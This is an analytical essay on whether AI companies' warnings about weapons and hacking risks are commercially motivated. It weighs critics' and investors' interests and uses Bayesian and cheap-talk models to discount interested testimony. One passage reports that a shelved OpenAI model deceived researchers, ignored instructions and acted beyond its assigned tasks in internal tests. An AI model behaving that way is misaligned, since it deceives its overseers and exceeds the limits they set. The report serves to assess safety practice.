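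Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who led the study of regulatory capture described earlier, has documented racist and sexist material in the huge image datasets that developers train on. She has argued that speculation about future AI distracts from the harm existing systems already do to people. Her argument concerns what governments should deal with first, so it can be true even if the weapons risk is real.

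Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, doubted the danger itself. He told Politico that claims of cataclysmic AI risk were "speculative science fiction" that bordered on fearmongering, and asked how likely the feared events were and how anyone knew. Those were fair questions in October 2023, when almost no measurements of uplift were public. He was talking about AI catastrophe in general, though, and later tests have provided part of the answer for cyberattacks and biology.

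Of these sceptics, only Venkatasubramanian gives much direct support to premise 4, that developers overstate the risk. The others mostly dispute which remedy is best or which problem is most urgent. The MacArthur Foundation and organisations linked to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar have funded both Birhane's laboratory and AI Now, so their agreement should be discounted as much as agreement among Open Philanthropy's grantees.

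### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while itself warning that such AI could escape human control. They also wrote that the company had weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and that it "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

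The Center organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed, and it took money from Open Philanthropy. In its summer newsletter, it made much the same case as Amodei about the dangers of open-weight models. It still publicly opposes Anthropic, despite the funding and its shared view of the danger.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it was trying to create "a race to the top on safety" and show that a careful company could also succeed commercially.

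The statement is less useful as evidence that Anthropic's lobbying was selfish. It is about self-improving AI and doesn't mention weapons or name a law or clause. Its signatories also disagree with one another about AI. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) singles out two of them: Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The heads of several groups that want to pause AI also signed. Wolf and Verdon may think Anthropic's preferred rules are too strict, while the pause campaigners probably think they are too weak.

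Some signatories also have a financial interest. Wolf's company benefits from the spread of open models. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, has advised xAI for a token salary. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are not among the hundred or so people named on the statement's website, though the director of Russell's research centre is.

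People with no product to sell can favour rules that hurt open models. In July 2026 the French developer Mistral complained that a safety index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute penalised open-source efforts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute does not sell a closed model, so a burden on open developers is not in itself a sign of a commercial motive. People can also agree with Anthropic about a danger and reject its remedy, so the institute's support for the warning would not show that a licence is better than a duty to report.

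Esvelt co-wrote the Llama 2 study, which warned about open weights, but his main proposals in 2022 were to screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor sewage for new pathogens, and develop better masks and germ-killing lights. These measures would protect people whether an attacker used an open model, a closed model or no model at all, and they would not put any AI developer at a disadvantage.

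## What a financial motive does and does not prove

Critics conclude that the companies' commercial motive explains their warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI do have a commercial interest in at least some rules, but how much that interest proves depends on what the critics are claiming.

### Gain, insincerity and falsehood

A critic who cites a company's financial motive may mean that the company gains from its warning, that it doesn't believe the warning, or that the warning is false. A locksmith who warns a street about burglars gains if people buy new locks, but he may still be sincerely worried, and there may really be burglars. Even if he invented the story, it could turn out to be true if a gang had moved in without his knowing.

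A critic who wants to show that Anthropic gains from a rule needs the rule's text and some idea of what it costs each company. A critic who wants to show that Anthropic is insincere needs evidence of what its executives believe. Only tests of the models, and of people using them, can show that the warning about weapons misuse is false.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Fallacies* describes a version that concerns self-interest, called the circumstantial ad hominem. Its example is industrialists whose studies find that pollution from their factories is within the law. The studies suit the industrialists but may still be sound, and checking the measurements would show whether they are.

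*Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, comes close to this fallacy. Miller argues that anyone with Amodei's financial stake in AI deserves "a modicum of skepticism" about his motives, which is fair. He then explains how regulation could hurt Anthropic's competitors, but he never examines whether a model can help someone make a weapon. His argument may be a good reason to read Anthropic's proposals closely, but it is not evidence about the biological risk.

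Another common argument is that Amodei can't think AI is dangerous, because he builds it. The encyclopedia compares this to ignoring a neighbour's advice to exercise because the neighbour never does. The neighbour's laziness doesn't affect whether exercise is healthy, though it may make us wonder whether he believes his own advice. Amodei's answer to that doubt, in his November essay, is that a careful company at the frontier can push the rest of the industry towards safer practices by attracting staff and customers whom its rivals then want to win back. The argument is coherent, but it also justifies building a very valuable company, so a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence of his sincerity beyond the argument itself.

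A financial interest does give a reason to trust a claim somewhat less, even if nobody is lying. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and pointed out that interests can distort sincere opinions too. He cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to sponsor studies of their most promising drugs. Even so, a reader who knew only who had paid for a report would be right to trust a favourable one less if the manufacturer had funded it.

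Goldman also warned that researchers across a whole field may overstate their evidence to outsiders when the field competes for funding. Outsiders find this harder to notice than one company's financial interest, and it could affect academics who study biological risk as well as AI developers.

Step 5 also treats motive and evidence as competing explanations, although both can be true. A company might study biological weapons out of concern about the danger and then publicise the results because publicity is good for business. By his own account, Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. But the 2016 paper he links to, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is about accidents, so it does not show an early concern with weapons. A financial interest acquired later can also keep someone believing a claim after the evidence for it has weakened.

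### An illustrative calculation

Probability theory gives a way to work out how large the discount should be. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that some risk is serious. A company with a commercial interest would warn about it with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it isn't. After hearing the company's warning, the listener should put the chance at

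(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69, or about 39%.

A company without the financial interest might have only a 0.2 probability of raising a false alarm. Its warning would have moved the listener's estimate from 30% to about 66%, so in this example the financial interest removes most of the warning's value as evidence.

A company's financial motive for warning about a risk does not make the risk less likely than it seemed before the warning. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is serious. If the company would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the risk is serious, its warning provides no information, and the listener's estimate should stay at 30%. The estimate should fall only if the company is more likely to warn about a minor risk than about a serious one. Proof that a developer's warnings were completely insincere would therefore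 not show that AI is harmless, and we would still have to judge the risk from whatever other evidence we had.

Suppose an expert with no financial interest also warns, and would do so with probability 0.7 if the risk is serious and 0.2 if it isn't. If the expert studied the question separately, the listener's probability that the risk is serious should rise from 39% to about 69%.

That increase is smaller if the expert relied on the company. Goldman proves that a second opinion adds nothing if the second person is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. The opinion of an expert who partly relied on the company adds something, but less than an independent opinion would. Suppose the expert has a 50% chance of repeating the company's warning and otherwise judges independently. The expert then warns with probability 0.85 if the risk is serious and 0.6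 if it isn't, and the listener's confidence that the risk is serious rises only to about 48%.

| What the listener has heard | Chance that the risk is serious |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| The company's warning | 39% |
| The company, and an expert who judged independently | 69% |
| The company, and an expert with a 50% chance of repeating it | 48% |
| The company, and an expert who always repeats it | 39% |

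In 2023, Anthropic privately briefed officials on its biology results. An official who then repeated the warning without seeing anyone else's data would belong in the last row, even if they were honest and well qualified.

On the same numbers, reassurance should count for much more than a warning. The company stays silent with probability 0.1 if the risk is serious and 0.4 if it isn't, so silence would lower the listener's estimate from 30% to about 10%. People reasonably give extra credit to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Anthropic's 2023 admission that its models probably still gave an attacker only a little help deserves some of that credit, as does the laboratory trial, partly funded by an industry body, that found no visible benefit from AI. But the credit should be limited, because a company that sells a chatbot also has a reason to reassure its customers.

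### Claims that officials can and cannot check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, isn't bound by it, and listeners can't verify it. Much of what developers said about biology in 2023 fits this definition. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such talk. In their model, a well-informed sender advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. When the sender's and receiver's interests differ, the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

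A simple case, again with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100 and every value is equally likely. Officials want rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants them 10 points stricter. If officials believed whatever figure the company gave, it would add 10 to the true one, so they can't take its figures at face value. But they can believe the company if it says only whether the danger is above or below 30.

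Officials who hear "below" set the strictness at 15, the midpoint of 0 to 30, and those who hear "above" set it at 65, the midpoint of 30 to 100. If the danger is exactly 30, the company wants a strictness of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 at any lower danger and 65 at any higher danger, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted rules only 2 points stricter than officials did, it could credibly distinguish five levels of danger. If it wanted them 25 or more points stricter, officials would learn nothing from what it said.

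The alarm in this example is also vaguer than the reassurance, because "above" covers 70 points and "below" covers only 30. Officials should therefore expect to learn less from an alarm than from a reassurance when the company has a financial stake.

All this assumes that the company wants rules stricter than the danger warrants. OpenAI lobbied mostly for light rules, which would give it a reason to understate danger to legislators. A warning from OpenAI would then deserve more weight than the accusers give it. A company may also want officials alarmed and customers calm, or the reverse, so a listener can't discount everything it says by the same amount.

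Officials are better placed when they can check the claims. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties that give verifiable information to a decision-maker. Such a party can withhold unfavorable facts but can't lie without being caught. An official who knows what a company wants and what it could have shown can assume that anything missing would have weakened its case. A company with good evidence therefore has a reason to produce it, even without a rival to argue back.

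Few officials know a great deal about AI. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties does not generally lead a naive or poorly informed decision-maker to a good decision, but that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The dispute over open-weight models partly meets that condition, because Nvidia would gladly publicise evidence that the danger is small, and Anthropic evidence that it is large. But both companies want investors to believe that AI is powerful, so neither has much reason to look for evidence that the models are less capable than the companies claim.

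Claims about biological misuse are harder to check than claims about hacking. Anthropic left details out of its 2023 testimony, but a company with strong evidence would also have withheld them for safety, so a sceptical official can't infer from the omission that the evidence was weak. To judge the evidence, the official would have to send in testers who can see the results in confidence. For hacking, outsiders confirmed a good part of what Anthropic had said about Claude Mythos Preview.

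Readers can also check a speaker's past predictions. Goldman thinks these may be a layperson's best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can judge today may later become one that anybody can judge. His example is an eclipse forecast, which anyone can confirm on the day. Amodei's forecast to the Senate had dates, but whether "models can supply the missing steps" is much harder to observe than whether an eclipse has occurred.

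### Decisions that cost money

A company's decision is good evidence that it believes its own warning if a company that didn't believe the warning would have decided differently. That depends on the decision's net cost. Suppose delaying a model loses $1.5 billion in sales and earns $1 billion in goodwill. A company that doubts the danger would lose $0.5 billion by delaying, so it doesn't delay. A company that believes in the danger also expects the delay to save it $0.8 billion in accidents and lawsuits. It expects to come out $0.3 billion ahead, so it delays. But if the goodwill were worth $2 billion, both companies would delay, and outsiders couldn't tell from the delay what either believed.

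Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. His statement alone doesn't prove this, but we can test it against several decisions made in 2026.

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave up sales to most customers and offered some free use to the rest. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the lost sales, and by June it had released a newer model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. A company with no concern for the public might also hesitate to sell a tool that can break into every major operating system, if only to avoid lawsuits. The restriction is fairly good evidence that Anthropic believed what it said about hacking, but it has no bearing on biology.

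On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that, in internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

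OpenAI had other new models to sell, which would have limited the cost of the cancellation. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, and according to Mowshowitz a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, particularly if customers are supposed to leave it to work alone, so a company that cared only about money might have shelved it too. The decision supports the view that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but the faults were unrelated to terrorists or hackers.

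In the most recent example, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's account. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

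According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues while the training is delayed.

Lifland estimates the delay's benefit to the world, but its value as a signal of sincerity depends on what the company loses by it. A company could lose a lot of money on a delay that achieves almost nothing. The benefit and the loss are related here, though, because if Anthropic's researchers keep making progress during the six weeks, the company probably loses much less than six weeks of its lead.

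Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that such a wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure isn't an independent check on that group's estimates. A 14-day wait that Anthropic kept up for years might set it back more than the six-week delay. But Amodei described the wait as an experiment, so the company could end it at any time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which could be another lasting setback.

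Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after the essay appeared. The shares had been volatile and the essay contained other news, so one morning's price can't show how much the delay mattered. But if investors reward a company for announcing a short delay, a company that privately doubts the danger would be willing to announce one too.

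Some earlier decisions seem to have involved a greater sacrifice. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) gives most weight to November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman and offered Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger with Anthropic. Amodei declined both, which Dubach calls the most expensive signal of credibility he could have sent. However, Amodei already ran a fast-growing company, and OpenAI was in chaos that month. Many founders who cared only about money would have turned the offer down.

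Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by money. The company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department then labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in March 2026, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September. Anthropic risked government business over a principle, which makes it more believable that its other principles are sincere. Yet that principle concerned what a government may do with AI, and the company has also retreated under pressure. Dubach notes that in early 2026 it replaced its main safety pledge with a nonbinding framework.

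### Danger as advertising

Customers can also take a warning that a product is dangerous as evidence that it works. A model that can break into any operating system can presumably help a bank find security flaws in its own systems, and a model with enough knowledge of virology to worry a biosecurity expert may be useful to a drug company. On this reading, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly to promote it, and the scarcity added to its appeal.

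The advertising theory fits some dangers much better than others. It fits hacking well, because attackers and defenders need the same skill. It fits deception by GPT-6.1 Astra poorly, because no business wants software that deceives it. Loss of control, the main subject of the companies' appeals in late 2026, falls in between, because it suggests a product that is powerful but that its manufacturer can't manage. Even if a warning does serve as advertising, it can still be accurate.

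The stock market listing gave the companies a particular reason to look powerful in 2026. Amodei published his first appeal to slow down on 12 September, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. In late September, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News suggested that the companies might stand to gain partly from the midterm elections and partly from the money that they and their investors could make from going public. Anthropic and OpenAI were presenting themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital.

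The listing can't explain why the warnings began, because Amodei gave his biology testimony more than three years earlier. It might explain why they became louder, but so might faster progress in AI. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The listing came at the same time, so we can't tell from the dates alone which of them mattered.

Alphabet and Microsoft offer a better comparison because they have traded publicly for decades and had no listing ahead of them. According to VandeHei and Allen, Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the direction of Amodei's September appeal, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said around the time of the November appeal that "there is no path forward without regulation". Their support is some evidence against the listing as the explanation, but it is weak because Google owns part of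 Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of unproven threats lets the companies avoid more awkward subjects, such as data centres, surveillance and the use of AI in war. If she is right, the warnings may have nothing to do with shutting out competitors.

### What the accusers stand to gain

If a financial interest reduces the weight of a warning, it must also reduce the weight of a denial. For this reason, Wei and colleagues doubted some accusations of regulatory capture, including those made by Andreessen, LeCun and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face.

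LeCun worked for Meta when he first made the accusation. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising and gave its Llama models away, so weak sales of AI models would hardly have hurt it, but rules against open release threatened its strategy. LeCun left at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a start-up developing "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. He no longer has a Meta salary to protect, but his company benefits if investors decide that language models are a dead end, which gives him a reason to describe them as too weak to be dangerous. However, he was calling language models limited well before he founded the company, so in his case too the belief came before this interest.

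Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models. Open-weight models let more companies run AI on their own hardware, and much of that hardware comes from Nvidia. Anthropic also wants strict controls on chip exports to China, which would cost Nvidia sales. Dubach describes a public quarrel over those controls in August 2025, in which Amodei accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of an "outrageous lie". Three months later, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it would also lose money if Anthropic failed.

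Ng founded AI Fund, which creates and invests in start-ups. Many such companies build their products on models that others have trained, and cheap open-weight models keep their costs down. But Ng also joined Amazon's board in 2024, and Amazon has committed about $8 billion to Anthropic, by Dubach's count. Part of his financial interest therefore conflicts with his public statements.

Andreessen Horowitz has backed Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, the three start-ups that WIRED thought might one day reach the $500 million revenue threshold in state laws. The firm is thus defending companies that could have to comply, as well as the tiny ones it emphasizes in public. It has also bought shares in OpenAI, which would profit from any barrier to competitors that licensing created. Marc Andreessen joined Meta's board in 2008.

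Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman replied that he had followed the government's ethics rules and that public service had cost him money. Those investments are a reason to examine his claims about start-ups carefully, but they don't disprove his point about fixed costs, just as Amodei's shares don't disprove the danger from engineered viruses.

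Investors on the other side also have financial interests. Vinod Khosla's firm invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, and in March 2024 Khosla argued against releasing the most powerful models openly, asking whether anyone would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Andreessen replied that Khosla was lobbying to ban open source. Each man's position suited much of his portfolio, and someone who knew only their investments could have guessed which side each would take.

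That guess would often be wrong for the large companies. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, yet both signed the letter defending open-weight models. Both also rent out the computers on which customers run those models. With financial interests this mixed, a critic can find a financial motive for almost any position a large technology company takes, so finding one proves very little.

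The earlier calculation also applies to a sceptic with a financial interest. Suppose an investor in open models would dismiss the risk with probability 0.9 if it is minor and 0.6 if it is serious. A listener who starts with a 30% probability that the risk is serious, and hears only the investor, should lower it to about 22%. If the listener also hears the company's warning, the two statements cancel and the estimate returns to 30%.
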